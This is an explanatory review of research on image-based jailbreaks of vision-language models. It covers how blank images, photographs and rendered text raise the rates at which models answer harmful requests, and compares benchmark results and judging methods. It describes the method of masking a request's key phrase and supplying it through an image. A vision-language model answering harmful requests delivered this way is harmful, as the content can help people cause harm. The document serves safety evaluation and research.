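# Harmful requests carried by pictures to vision-language models

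## How a picture can carry a request, and how compliance is measured

A vision-language model combines a language model with an image encoder so that it can respond to text and images together. Such a model sometimes answers a harmful request when an image shows the request's key object or action, even though it refuses the same request in plain text. An image of written words can have the same effect, and a blank image can too in some models, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect comes from what the picture shows.

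### From pixels to tokens

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and predicts the next token from the vectors that came before. An image must also be turned into vectors before the model can process it.

The image encoder first cuts the image into a grid of small squares called patches and computes a vector for each. Further processing mixes in information from the rest of the image, so the final vectors capture both local detail and overall structure, as the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) explains. A projection layer then converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. The language model receives the resulting vectors, called visual tokens, in one sequence with the user's text. In the Qwen 2.5 VL models, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), visual tokens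 sit in the context "like the embedding of any other token".

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, write the whole computation in one line:

$$y = M([W \cdot E(i),\ t])$$

Here *i* is the image, *t* the text, *E* the encoder, *W* the projection layer, *M* the language model and *y* the response. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an early open model in which *W* is a single matrix. The later Qwen3-VL models use a small two-layer network that merges each two-by-two block of image vectors into one token. The number of visual tokens also differs by model. LLaVA divides an image into 576 patches and keeps a token for each (*Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, 2024). Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches down to 256 tokens (*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models*,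 2026). A blank image goes through the same steps, so it also adds hundreds of tokens to the input.

Developers teach language models to refuse harmful requests in a separate round of safety training, mostly with written examples. They connect the model to an image encoder later, for a different purpose. Liu, Li and colleagues first trained LLaVA's projection layer alone on 595,000 captioned images, then trained it together with the language model on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about images. Neither stage was designed to teach refusal. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) write in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* that vision-language models typically inherit their safety from the language model and get little safety training with images, partly because unsafe image-and-text examples are harder to collect than unsafe sentences.

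Pretraining gives a model abilities across a very wide range of inputs, but safety training covers a smaller range. An input covered by pretraining but not by safety training can get a competent answer and no refusal. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt called this mismatched generalization in *Jailbroken* (2023). Images are a plausible case, because a model can learn to recognise an object from a vast number of captioned photographs while learning to refuse requests about it only from sentences that name it.

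This gives a reason to expect failures but doesn't show that they occur. Visual tokens pass through the same layers as words, so refusal learned from text might well extend to them. Developers can also include images in later training. The Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training all three components jointly on image and text data, followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward) on tasks of both kinds. Experimenters therefore have to measure how far safety training extends to images in each model.

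### The input forms

The key phrase of a request is the word or phrase that would make it harmful. In the harmless example "Explain how to fold a paper crane", "paper crane" stands in for the key phrase. The experiments present a request in some of the following ways.

| Input form | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Explain how to fold a paper crane | None |
| Content-free image | Explain how to fold a paper crane | A blank canvas or random noise |
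| Unrelated photograph | Explain how to fold a paper crane | A street scene |
| Picture beside the full request | Explain how to fold a paper crane | A paper crane |
| Picture in place of the key phrase | Explain how to fold [reference to the image] | A paper crane |
| Rendered text | Explain how to fold [reference to the image] | The words "paper crane" |
| Picture with caption | Explain how to fold [reference to the image] | A paper crane with the words "paper crane" below it |

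A picture here depicts an object, action or scene and contains no writing that states the request. It may be a photograph or a generated image. Rendered text, which many papers call typography, is words drawn as an image. A caption is rendered text that states the key phrase and is joined to a picture.

Experiments differ in how much of a request they draw as text in the image. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of harmful requests paired with images, draws only the key phrase, while *MMJailBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the whole instruction. A picture cannot easily replace a whole instruction. A photograph of a paper crane can stand for the noun, but the accompanying text has to supply "explain how to fold". The photograph is also more ambiguous than the words, because it could stand for a bird, a decoration or a sheet of paper. When models comply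 more often with rendered text than with a picture, part of the reason may simply be that the text is easier to understand.

### Explicit and masked requests

In an explicit request, the text states the whole request, whatever image comes with it. A masked request replaces the key phrase with a reference to the image. The first four rows of the table use explicit requests and the last three use masked ones. The two kinds test different things, though reports often describe both as attacks "with a harmful image".

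When a request is explicit, the text conveys what the user wants without the image. If the model refuses the text alone but answers once a picture is attached, then the picture has weakened the refusal.

With a masked request, the model has to work out the key phrase from the image before it can answer harmfully. Compliance may rise because of something about pictures, or simply because the text no longer contains the phrase that safety training taught the model to refuse. Comparing an explicit plain-text request with a masked request and a picture can't separate these explanations, because both the wording and the image change. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, raise this objection to HADES, an attack by Li, Guo and colleagues that alters the text as well as the image. The objection does not apply to the preliminary tests in the HADES paper,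 where photographs accompany explicit requests. In their own experiments, Chen and colleagues vary the image while keeping the harmful instruction byte-for-byte identical.

Masked requests still allow a fair comparison if the text stays the same and only the image changes, for example from a picture of an object to an image of its written name. This shows which image gets more harmful answers, but not how much the masking itself contributed.

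Some experimenters vary the text and the image independently. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of eight image conditions with each of three kinds of text: a full harmful request, an unrelated harmless request, and a neutral query that asks for the steps of whatever activity the image shows. The neutral query is the extreme case of masking, since the text names neither the object nor the action and any harm has to come from the image. The harmless request tests whether a harmful image makes a model refuse a question it should answer.

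### Attack success rate and refusal rate

Suppose an experimenter sends *N* harmful requests to a model. A judge, which may be a person or another model, labels each response. Let *hᵢ* equal 1 if the judge finds that response *i* answers the request with harmful content, and 0 otherwise. Let *rᵢ* equal 1 if response *i* declines the request, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i \qquad\qquad \text{refusal rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i$$

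The refusal rate has to be measured separately from the attack success rate, because a response can be neither harmful nor a refusal. The model may describe the image, answer a different question or produce nonsense. Liu, Zhu and colleagues added the refusal rate to their benchmark because a model that cannot read the image or follow the instruction looks safe if attack success is the only measure. An invented example with 100 masked requests per model shows the problem.

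| Model | Harmful answers | Refusals | Neither | Attack success rate | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reads the image and usually refuses | 10 | 85 | 5 | 10% | 85% |
| B, reads the image and usually answers | 70 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 20% |
| C, usually misreads the image | 10 | 5 | 85 | 10% | 5% |

Models A and C have the same attack success rate, but only A recognised the requests as harmful. C mostly failed to understand them, and a version of C with better image recognition might behave like B.

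Wang, Wang and colleagues account for misreading with a conditional attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of requests the model understood. This rate is the better guide to whether a model would refuse what it understands. If all the responses in the "neither" column are misreadings, the conditional rate is 10 out of 95 for model A, or about 11%, and 10 out of 15 for model C, or about 67%. Model C's rate is based on only 15 requests, probably the ones with the clearest images, and they may not resemble the rest. The ordinary rate is still the better guide to what a user could get out of the model today.

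### The judge

Both rates depend on who or what labels the responses. Human readers are accurate but slow. A keyword rule, which searches a response for stock phrases of refusal, takes almost no computation, but it measures the response's format rather than its content. *SoK* (2025), a review of prompt security, points out that such a rule counts a harmless reply as a success if it lacks a refusal phrase, and misses a harmful answer that opens with a warning. The experiments named above therefore rely mainly on language models as judges, and some also compare a sample of the labels with human ones.

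The standard for success varies too. In *From LLMs to MLLMs*, a survey of jailbreaking research, Wang, Long and colleagues (2024) distinguish three standards. The loosest counts any response that isn't a refusal as a success. A stricter one requires the response to be on topic and harmful, and the strictest requires content that would substantially help someone do harm. Model C in the table has a 10% attack success rate, which rises to 95% under the loosest standard because every misreading then counts as a success. A single benchmark can also mix standards. On legal, financial and health questions, MM-SafetyBench classes a reply as safe if it disclaims professional competence and warns of the risks, which is a very different test from the one it applies to requests about violence.

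Many judges give a score, and the experimenter picks a cutoff for success. Wang, Wang and colleagues count a response as a success at 4 or more on a scale of 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 1, built from ratings of how specific and how convincing the response is, and set the cutoff at 0.5. These choices can affect the measured success rate as much as the attack does. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares judges on one fixed set of 1,040 responses to text attacks. On a five-point scale, raising the cutoff from 3 to the maximum score lowered the attack success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%. Changing the judge can even reverse which model appears more vulnerable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a case where a rule-based judge put one attack's success at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% on Haiku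 and 36% on Sonnet.

Masked requests are also harder to judge, because a judge that receives only the masked text has to infer the request from the response. *SoK* reports that one widely used judge model changed its verdicts on the same saved responses by 71 to 87 percentage points, depending on whether it received the original request or the disguised version. That test used text attacks, but a judge of masked requests can likewise be given either version. For these reasons, comparing rates across papers is unreliable. Comparisons within one paper, under one judge, are safer, provided that the judge works equally well on every form of input.

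### Differences and controls

Most of the evidence consists of differences between two rates, measured in percentage points. If a model answers 20% of harmful requests in plain text and 50% with a picture attached, the attack success rate has risen by 30 percentage points, or 150% in relative terms. Points are more useful here because a move from 1% to 3% triples the rate but adds only two harmful answers per hundred requests. They are less informative near the top of the scale, where the rate for a model that already answers 95% of requests can rise by at most 5 points.

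A rise of 30 points does not yet belong to the picture. Attaching any image changes the input: it adds hundreds of tokens and brings into play whatever the model learned from image data. A content-free control separates these effects from what the picture depicts. Suppose the same explicit requests have an attack success rate of 35% with a blank canvas attached. Then

$$\underbrace{50 - 20}_{\text{total: } 30} \;=\; \underbrace{(35 - 20)}_{\text{any image: } 15} \;+\; \underbrace{(50 - 35)}_{\text{this picture: } 15}$$

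and half of the apparent effect comes from the presence of an image. Without the blank canvas an experimenter would credit all 30 points to the picture. The error can also run the other way: if the blank canvas lowers the rate to 10%, the picture's content is responsible for 40 points and the plain comparison understates it. An unrelated photograph tightens the control, because it has the colour and detail of a real scene but no connection with the request.

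Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, also test neutral filler text with no image, to see whether a longer input has the same effect. They include harmless requests that sound risky, because a drop in refusals of harmful requests could have two explanations. If the model refuses fewer harmful requests but just as many harmless ones, it has become worse at telling them apart. If it refuses fewer of both, it may be refusing less of everything, which is a change in its refusal threshold.

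A blank image is a poor control for masked requests. If the prompt is "Explain how to fold [reference to the image]" and the image is blank, the request doesn't specify what to fold, so a low attack success rate is not evidence of safety. The informative baselines are other images that supply the same key phrase. A study could also supply the phrase in a separate line of text, without an image, to measure the effect of the indirection alone.

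Chance limits the precision of all these comparisons. A rate near 50% measured on 300 requests has a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points, and models that sample their words at random can answer the same request differently on a second attempt. Sending the same requests in every condition removes some of this noise, because the experimenter can then count how many requests changed from refusal to answer and how many changed from answer to refusal.

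## Photographs shown beside an explicit harmful request

Attaching a photograph to an explicit harmful request directly tests whether a picture weakens refusal. Liu and colleagues ran this test in a November 2023 pilot for MM-SafetyBench, and Li and colleagues ran it in 2024 in the preliminary experiments of the HADES paper. Both groups used models from 2023 and photographs found by web search. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested, so the rates below are historical.

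### Relevant and unrelated photographs in the MM-SafetyBench pilot

Liu and colleagues sent 300 harmful requests to LLaVA-1.5, the successor to the open model LLaVA. They paired the requests with either matching Google images or random, unrelated ones. With unrelated images, the attack success rate was about 5.1% for requests about illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech.

On their project page, Liu and colleagues describe the success rate with relevant images as "much higher" in the three categories they tested. They published the rates for these images as bars in a chart, with no figures in the text, so the size of the increase is known only roughly.

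The pilot compares one set of photographs with another, so the presence of an image alone can't explain the gap between them. Some aspect of how the picture matches the request must matter.

The unrelated photographs seem to have had almost no effect. On the full benchmark's questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a text-only attack success rate of 5.25% for illegal activity and 3.78% for hate speech, close to the pilot's rates with unrelated images. The comparison is rough, because the pilot's questions may differ from the benchmark's, and its 300 requests covered three categories, an average of only 100 each. With a measured rate of 5% on 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the pilot could easily have missed a small effect, though not a very large one.

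### The four conditions in HADES

Li and colleagues built a larger test with a blank image as the control. GPT-4 generated 50 keywords for each of five categories: violence, financial and property crime, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse. It then wrote three instructions for each keyword, for a total of 750. The researchers retrieved five Google images per keyword and kept the one with the highest score from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. The three instructions for each keyword therefore seem to share a photograph, so the test probably uses about 250 different pictures.

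They ran every instruction in four conditions. The first used the backbone, which is the language model before it was trained on images. The other three used the vision-language model with text only, with a blank 500-by-500-pixel image, and with the harmful photograph. The judge was Beaver-dam-7B, a model trained on human labels of harmful content.

Four of the six models were open. Two were versions of LLaVA-1.5, one with all of its language model's weights retrained and one fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. The other two, MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4, were built on Llama-2-Chat. The closed models were Google's Gemini Pro Vision and OpenAI's GPT-4V. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. Its last two columns split the rise over text alone into the percentage points that came with a blank image and those that the photograph added.

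| Model | Backbone | Text only | Blank image | Harmful photograph | Any image | This photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.93 | 26.13 | 54.13 | 68.13 | +28.00 | +14.00 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (LoRA) | 28.93 | 26.67 | 51.73 | 62.80 | +25.06 | +11.07 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 0.13 | 8.67 | 34.00 | 43.87 | +25.33 | +9.87 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.13 | 2.80 | 8.80 | 23.47 | +6.00 | +14.67 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.50 | 0.00 | 23.33 | 30.67 | +23.33 | +7.34 |
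| GPT-4V | 1.07 | 4.80 | 3.87 | 7.20 | −0.93 | +3.33 |

Li and colleagues report changes relative to the backbone language model, so their figures combine the effect of adding an image with the effect of image training, which they treat as a separate cause. Subtracting the rate with an image from the same model's text-only rate holds the training constant.

In four of the six models, most of the rise came with the blank image. It accounted for 28 of the 42 points in LLaVA-1.5, and for between two thirds and about three quarters of the rise in the LoRA version, MiniGPT-v2 and Gemini Pro Vision. In MiniGPT-4, more of the rise came from the photograph, which added almost 15 points, compared with 6 from the blank image.

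The photograph itself usually added less than the blank image did, but its effect was much more consistent. It produced a higher rate than the blank image in all six models overall, and in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and category. The three exceptions were all in GPT-4V, with two ties and one slight fall. In LLaVA-1.5, the photograph added between 11 and 16 points in every category, while the blank image added from 16 points for animal abuse to 40 for privacy violation.

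GPT-4V's low rates correspond to 36 harmful answers out of 750 with text only, 29 with the blank image and 54 with the photograph. The drop from 36 to 29 could easily be due to chance. The rise from 29 to 54 is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than 750 independent requests would provide, because requests that share a keyword and a photograph are not fully independent. Nearly all the extra harmful answers concerned financial crime and privacy. On violence, GPT-4V gave slightly fewer harmful answers with the photograph than with text alone.

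Gemini's rate of exactly zero on 750 text-only requests is odd, because its backbone answered 7.5% of them and adding a blank image brought Gemini's rate to 23%. The model may have refused every request, but a filter around the model or a series of failed calls would also produce a zero. A refusal rate would help to tell these apart, but Li and colleagues report only attack success. The rate with a blank image is still about 16 points above the backbone's, which is a large effect.

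### Harmful photographs or relevant ones

Li and colleagues conclude that the harmfulness of a model's answers is "positively correlated with the harmfulness of the image content". Their four conditions support a narrower claim, because they compared only two levels of harmfulness, a blank canvas and one set of photographs. The photographs also differ from the canvas in at least three ways: they are natural images, they relate to the request, and many of them show something harmful.

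The images' effect could plausibly come from their relevance rather than their harmfulness, because CLIP ranked the candidates by how well they matched the keyword and nobody scored how harmful they looked. A keyword for a crime might equally lead to a violent scene or to an ordinary object that is harmful only in the context of the request.

The pilot helps with one of the three differences. LLaVA-1.5 gave far more harmful answers with relevant photographs than with unrelated ones, so the fact that the image is a photograph is not enough to explain the effect in that model. The pilot doesn't separate relevance from harm, because an image search for a harmful request tends to return pictures that are both relevant and harmful, while a random image is usually neither. The pilot lacks a control that uses a harmless photograph on the same subject, such as a locked front door beside a request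 about burglary. A harmful photograph on a different subject would complete the comparison.

Another result from the HADES paper favours relevance as the explanation. When Li and colleagues replaced the photograph with an image of the written keyword and left the full request in the text, LLaVA-1.5 reached 65.60%, only 2.5 points below its rate with the harmful photograph. A written word depicts no violence or injury, so if the harmful scene accounted for most of the effect, the rate should have fallen much further. But the word still has a harmful meaning, so this result is stronger evidence against the scene's visual content being the cause than against harmfulness in general.

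In a later test, they also found some evidence of a gradual effect. Attack success rose as a language model steered the generated pictures towards greater harm over several rounds. Those pictures accompanied masked requests and captions, so the result does not directly apply to photographs shown beside explicit requests.

### Why the experiments disagree about LLaVA-1.5

In both experiments, a relevant photograph raised LLaVA-1.5's attack success rate, but the results differed for images unrelated to the request. In the pilot, the rate with an unrelated photograph stayed near the text-only rate, while in HADES a blank image raised the rate from 26% with text alone to 54%. The experiments used different requests, judges and images, and each of these could have contributed to the discrepancy.

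The HADES requests were probably worded more mildly than those in MM-SafetyBench. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid openly harmful words when it wrote them, and LLaVA-1.5 answered 26% of them harmfully without an image. Even where the subjects overlap, the rates differ widely, at 40% for financial and property crime in HADES and 5.25% for illegal activity in MM-SafetyBench. A model may already be close to answering many of the milder requests, so a slight weakening of refusal would lead it to answer many more of them, but few of the requests it refuses firmly.

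A simple calculation shows how far this explanation can go. Suppose that requests are spread along a bell curve according to how readily the model answers them, and that attaching an image moves the whole curve by a fixed amount *s*. Then

$$p_{\text{image}} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{text}}) + s\right)$$

where *p* is the attack success rate and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a position on the curve into a share of requests. LLaVA-1.5's move from 26.13% to 54.13% gives *s* ≈ 0.74. Applying the same shift to the MM-SafetyBench text-only rates predicts about 19% for illegal activity and 15% for hate speech. The pilot found 5.1% and 2.3%.

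So if the bell curve is right, firmer refusals would shrink the effect in percentage points but not remove it. The HADES categories fit this pattern. Self-harm had the lowest text-only rate for LLaVA-1.5, at 10%, and the blank image still tripled it to 31%. But the bell curve is an assumption, and openly harmful requests might resist a shift more than it implies. Results from newer models are consistent with that possibility. Chen and colleagues attached an unrelated photograph to explicit requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests, and the attack success rate did not come close to doubling on GPT-4o, where it fell from 1.3% to 0.0%, or on GLM-4.1V-Thinking, where it rose from 8.6% to 10.9%.

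Part of the difference in text-only rates may come from the judges. Li and colleagues checked Beaver-dam-7B against three human annotators, and the rates agreed to within about 3 points in every category. But they made this check on the output of their finished attack, where the judge labelled about 90% of the responses harmful. With so few harmless responses in the sample, the check could barely detect whether the judge labels harmless text as harmful too often.

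Suppose a judge catches every harmful response but also flags one in five harmless responses as harmful. If 90% of the responses are truly harmful, the measured rate is 92%, close to the true rate. If only 5% are harmful, the measured rate is 24%. An error of that size could produce most of the gap between the text-only rates in the two experiments.

It would not explain the doubling, though. Under the same invented error, measured rates of 26.13% and 54.13% correspond to true rates of about 8% and 43%, so correcting for the judge makes the blank image's effect larger. The judge could create the rise only if its errors were more common when an image was present. That could happen if the blank image turned short refusals into longer, vaguer replies that mention the harmful subject without helping, and Beaver-dam-7B flagged those. Having people check the text-only and blank-image responses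 would have tested this.

MM-SafetyBench's GPT-4 judge, by contrast, may undercount harmful replies. It receives the answer without the question, so it could miss a reply that is harmful only in light of what the user asked. If the pilot used the same procedure, its rates may all be somewhat low. The judge must have detected some harm, though, since the relevant photographs still produced a much higher rate.

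Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a blank canvas and a street scene affect the model differently. They found that one LLaVA-1.5 checkpoint refused less with a blank image, and that unrelated photographs reduced refusal nearly as much. Based on that evidence, the pilot's random images should have reduced refusal too.

They measured refusals, however, while the pilot measured harmful answers. A model that receives a harmful request and a photograph of a beach might talk about the beach, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. Liu and colleagues saw this in their main benchmark, where MiniGPT-4 described an image instead of answering the question that came with it. A blank canvas gives the model nothing to describe, so a model that doesn't refuse is more likely to address the request. A relevant photograph would also keep the reply on the subject. If this happened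 in the pilot, unrelated photographs could have weakened refusal without producing many harmful answers, and the two sets of results would be consistent. The pilot has no published refusal rates to confirm this.

Of the three differences, the requests and the judges are the most likely reasons the text-only rates differ so much. Neither fully explains why a blank image had a large effect in one experiment while an unrelated photograph had almost none in the other. The off-topic replies could plausibly explain the rest, but this is untested. Researchers could settle most of the question by running both sets of requests on LLaVA-1.5 with blank, unrelated and relevant images, and having both judges label every response.

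## Generated pictures compared with rendered text

In the tests with photographs, the text already stated the whole request. In the main experiment of MM-SafetyBench, Liu and colleagues moved the key phrase from the text to the image, where it appeared as a generated picture, as rendered text, or as the picture with a caption. The open models of 2023 gave far more harmful answers to rendered text than to generated pictures, and other groups have since found the same.

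### The questions and the images

The benchmark covers 13 scenarios that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. GPT-4 wrote the questions, and Liu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, which left 1,680. Eight of the scenarios are clearly harmful, including illegal activity, malware and fraud. Two concern politics, and three concern professional advice on law, money and health.

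GPT-4 also identified the key phrase in each question and rewrote the question to refer to the image instead. Liu and colleagues sent each rewritten question to the model three times, each time with a different image, for a total of 5,040 pairs. The first image was a picture that Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, made from the key phrase. The second was rendered text, with the phrase in black letters on a white background. The third placed the picture above the rendered text. As a baseline, they also sent the original question with no image.

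Only the baseline is an explicit request, so it is fairer to compare the picture with the rendered text, which came with the same masked question. That comparison is still flawed because the shared question, as the paper describes it, describes the image as showing a phrase, which is true only of the rendered text. A model that took this literally would look for words in the picture and find none.

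### Results on LLaVA-1.5

The table gives attack success rates in per cent for LLaVA-1.5-7B, the smaller of two versions that Liu and colleagues tested in full.

| Scenario | Questions | Text only | Picture | Rendered text | Picture with caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 97 | 5.25 | 22.68 | 79.38 | 77.32 |
| Hate speech | 163 | 3.78 | 16.56 | 39.88 | 47.85 |
| Malware | 44 | 26.32 | 20.45 | 65.91 | 70.45 |
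| Physical harm | 144 | 13.17 | 20.14 | 60.42 | 62.50 |
| Economic harm | 122 | 3.03 | 4.10 | 14.75 | 15.57 |
| Fraud | 154 | 9.24 | 20.13 | 72.73 | 66.88 |
| Pornography | 109 | 18.91 | 11.93 | 53.21 | 53.21 |
| Privacy violation | 139 | 11.34 | 12.95 | 55.40 | 51.08 |
| Political lobbying | 153 | 84.27 | 73.86 | 94.77 | 96.73 |
| Legal opinion | 130 | 79.38 | 92.31 | 94.62 | 96.92 |
| Financial advice | 167 | 92.16 | 97.00 | 99.40 | 100.00 |
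| Health consultation | 109 | 90.89 | 99.08 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Government decisions | 149 | 95.35 | 98.66 | 99.33 | 99.33 |
| **Mean of the first eight named above, without lobbying** | 972 | 11.4 | 16.1 | 55.2 | 55.6 |
| **Mean of the other five** | 708 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 98.6 |
| **Mean of all 13** | 1,680 | 41.01 | 45.37 | 71.52 | 72.14 |

Of the 97 questions about illegal activity, the model gave harmful answers to about 5 as plain text, 22 with the picture, 77 with the rendered phrase and 75 with both. Replacing the picture with the rendered phrase therefore added about 55 harmful answers while the text stayed the same. The difference of two answers between the rendered phrase alone and the combined image could easily be chance.

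The 13-billion-parameter version gave almost the same averages: 44.55% for text only, 45.16% with the picture, 72.15% with rendered text and 72.91% with both. In both versions, the picture barely changed the overall average, while rendered text raised it by about 30 points.

Those averages understate the gap between pictures and words. In the political scenarios, a reply counts as safe only if the model declines to take part, and the professional ones require a disclaimer and a warning. LLaVA-1.5-7B failed these tests 88% of the time with no image at all, which left at most 12 points for any image to add. In the eight clearly harmful scenarios, rendered text led the picture by 39.1 points, but in the other five it led by only 5.4. The overall average blends the two:

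$$\frac{8 \times 39.1 + 5 \times 5.4}{13} \approx 26.1$$

The blend also misrepresents the baseline. A text-only rate of 41% suggests that the model answers two in five harmful requests, but it answered about one in nine of the clearly harmful ones. Across the 972 questions in the eight scenarios, the model gave 154 harmful answers with the picture and 523 with rendered text, a difference far too large to be due to chance. The larger version shows the same pattern, with means of 15.6%, 16.1%, 56.1% and 57.0% across the four columns.

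Economic harm is an exception among the eight scenarios, with low rates in every column. The scenario includes gambling, payday lending and multi-level marketing, which are legal in many places, so a judge given only the answer may often classify it as harmless.

On the smaller model, the picture lowered the attack success rate for malware, pornography and political lobbying. On the larger model, it lowered the rate for those three scenarios and also, by less than a point, for government decisions. The biggest drop was for malware on the larger model, from 32.14% to 11.36%. These differences are less exact than they look, because several text-only percentages do not correspond to a whole number of questions (26.32% of the 44 malware questions is 11.6). The percentages with images do. Liu and colleagues may have averaged the text-only rates over several runs or measured them on a different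 set of questions.

### The same test on five models

In *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and four other open models on the eight clearly harmful scenarios. They had GPT-4 judge the responses and then checked its verdicts by hand. They report the share of harmless responses, so the attack success rates below are 100 minus their figures.

| Model | Text only | Picture | Rendered text | Picture with caption |
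|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 18.1 | 15.0 | 51.9 | 51.2 |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 19.7 | 12.6 | 52.4 | 52.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 18.6 | 17.7 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 7.9 | 2.6 | 41.6 | 47.5 |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 13.8 | 13.6 | 48.1 | 46.0 |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the averages Gou and colleagues report for the two written conditions do not match the rates they report for each scenario, so the table uses the means of those rates.

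Rendered text raised the attack success rate by 31 to 34 points over plain text in all five models, while a generated picture did not raise it in any of them. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, Liu and colleagues had found that the picture raised the rate by about 5 points, but Gou and colleagues found that it lowered the rate by 3. Their rates with the picture were close, at 16.1% and 15.0%, so the disagreement is mainly about the text-only baseline. The safest reading is that, on average, a masked request with a generated picture succeeded about as often as the plain explicit request.

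The picture lowered the rate in some scenarios, and this looks like a real pattern. Gou and colleagues found lower rates with the picture for malware and pornography in all five models. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the malware rate fell from 52.3% to 15.9%, and the rate for political lobbying, which they tested separately, fell from 95.4% to 59.5%.

Two other groups repeated the test on LLaVA-1.5-7B with newer judges. *VLSBench* (2024) used GPT-4o-mini and reports results close to the originals. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-mini and measured average rates of 20.76% with the picture and 66.08% with rendered text. However, some newer models refuse written phrases more readily than pictures.

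### Why the pictures did less than the words

A model can read the key phrase in rendered text but has to infer it from a generated picture. The inference can fail if the generator draws the phrase badly, the scene fits many descriptions, or the phrase has no characteristic appearance. Malware, for instance, would probably be drawn as a screen or a person at a computer. In an example from Gou and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5-7B was given a picture generated from a phrase about computer crime and offered steps for a "computer-related project", starting with setting up a workspace.

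But a low attack success rate could also mean that the model recognised the request in the picture and refused it. Refusal rates would show how often this happened, though Liu and colleagues do not report them separately for each kind of image. Other evidence suggests that refusal explains little of the low rate for LLaVA-1.5. When Zhang, He and colleagues replaced the key phrase with newly generated pictures in six harmful scenarios, LLaVA-1.5-7B refused between 0% and 9.2% of the requests, depending on the scenario. If it refused requests with the original pictures about as rarely, most of those that failed got a reply that was neither harmful nor a refusal.

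The political and professional scenarios provide a more direct test because the models hardly ever declined those questions. In the financial advice scenario, Qwen-VL-Chat gave unsafe answers to every question in plain text and to 97.0% of them with rendered text. The rate dropped to 43.1% with the picture. The model probably failed to identify what the question was about, since a model with no tendency to refuse these questions is unlikely to start refusing because of a picture. Many phrases in these scenarios, such as "data privacy law", are too abstract for a picture to show clearly. Gou and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may interpret an image as harmless when it contains no text.

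The HADES results also suggest this. The text prompt stated the full request, and the harmful photograph did only 2.5 points better than the written keyword on LLaVA-1.5. In MM-SafetyBench, where the model needs the image to work out the key phrase, rendered text did 39 points better than pictures. The two experiments differ in their requests, judges and pictures, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the results are what one would expect if words and pictures affected refusal about equally and differed mainly in how clearly they conveyed the key phrase.

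If the model answers harmfully at the same rate whenever it has understood the request, whichever image supplied the phrase, then rates of 16.1% for pictures and 55.2% for rendered text would mean that it identified the phrase from the picture only about 29% as often as from the words (16.1/55.2). That is plausible for the image generators and vision-language models of 2023. An experimenter could check this by asking the model what each image shows, then comparing attack success on only the requests where it answered correctly.

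If ambiguity is the cause, clearer pictures should raise the attack success rate. Zhang, He and colleagues generated new pictures for MM-SafetyBench++, their revision of the benchmark. They expanded each key phrase into a description of actions, surroundings and objects, and used Qwen-Image, a more recent generator. The new pictures matched their phrases better on two automatic measures. The CLIP score rose from 0.21 to 0.25, and a similar score from another model, BLIP-2, rose from 0.52 to 0.67. The attack success rate rose from 22.72% to 41.04%. These rates are probably for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because the researchers report the same 22.72% for that model elsewhere.

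This is good evidence that picture quality matters, though it doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity. The new pictures are also more realistic and may look more harmful, and either property could raise the rate. The revised benchmark covers only six scenarios, so part of the rise may come from a different mix of questions. A cleaner experiment would keep the questions fixed and have people rate how easily they could name the key phrase from each picture.

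### Models that looked safe because they misread the image

Liu and colleagues ran the benchmark on 12 open models and found that some of the lowest attack success rates came from models that had not understood the request. They sort the failures into three kinds. Some models misread the rendered words or misunderstood the picture. Others did not follow the instruction and described the image instead. Others asked for more context or gave answers too thin to be useful, which Liu and colleagues call overfitting. They attribute this behaviour in CogVLM to training that discouraged it from inventing details.

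Refusal rates, measured on a smaller set of 168 questions, support this reading. None of the tested models combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate. IDEFICS gave few harmful answers because its answers were off topic. LLaVA-1.5 could follow the requests and seldom refused them, although a short safety instruction before the question made it much safer.

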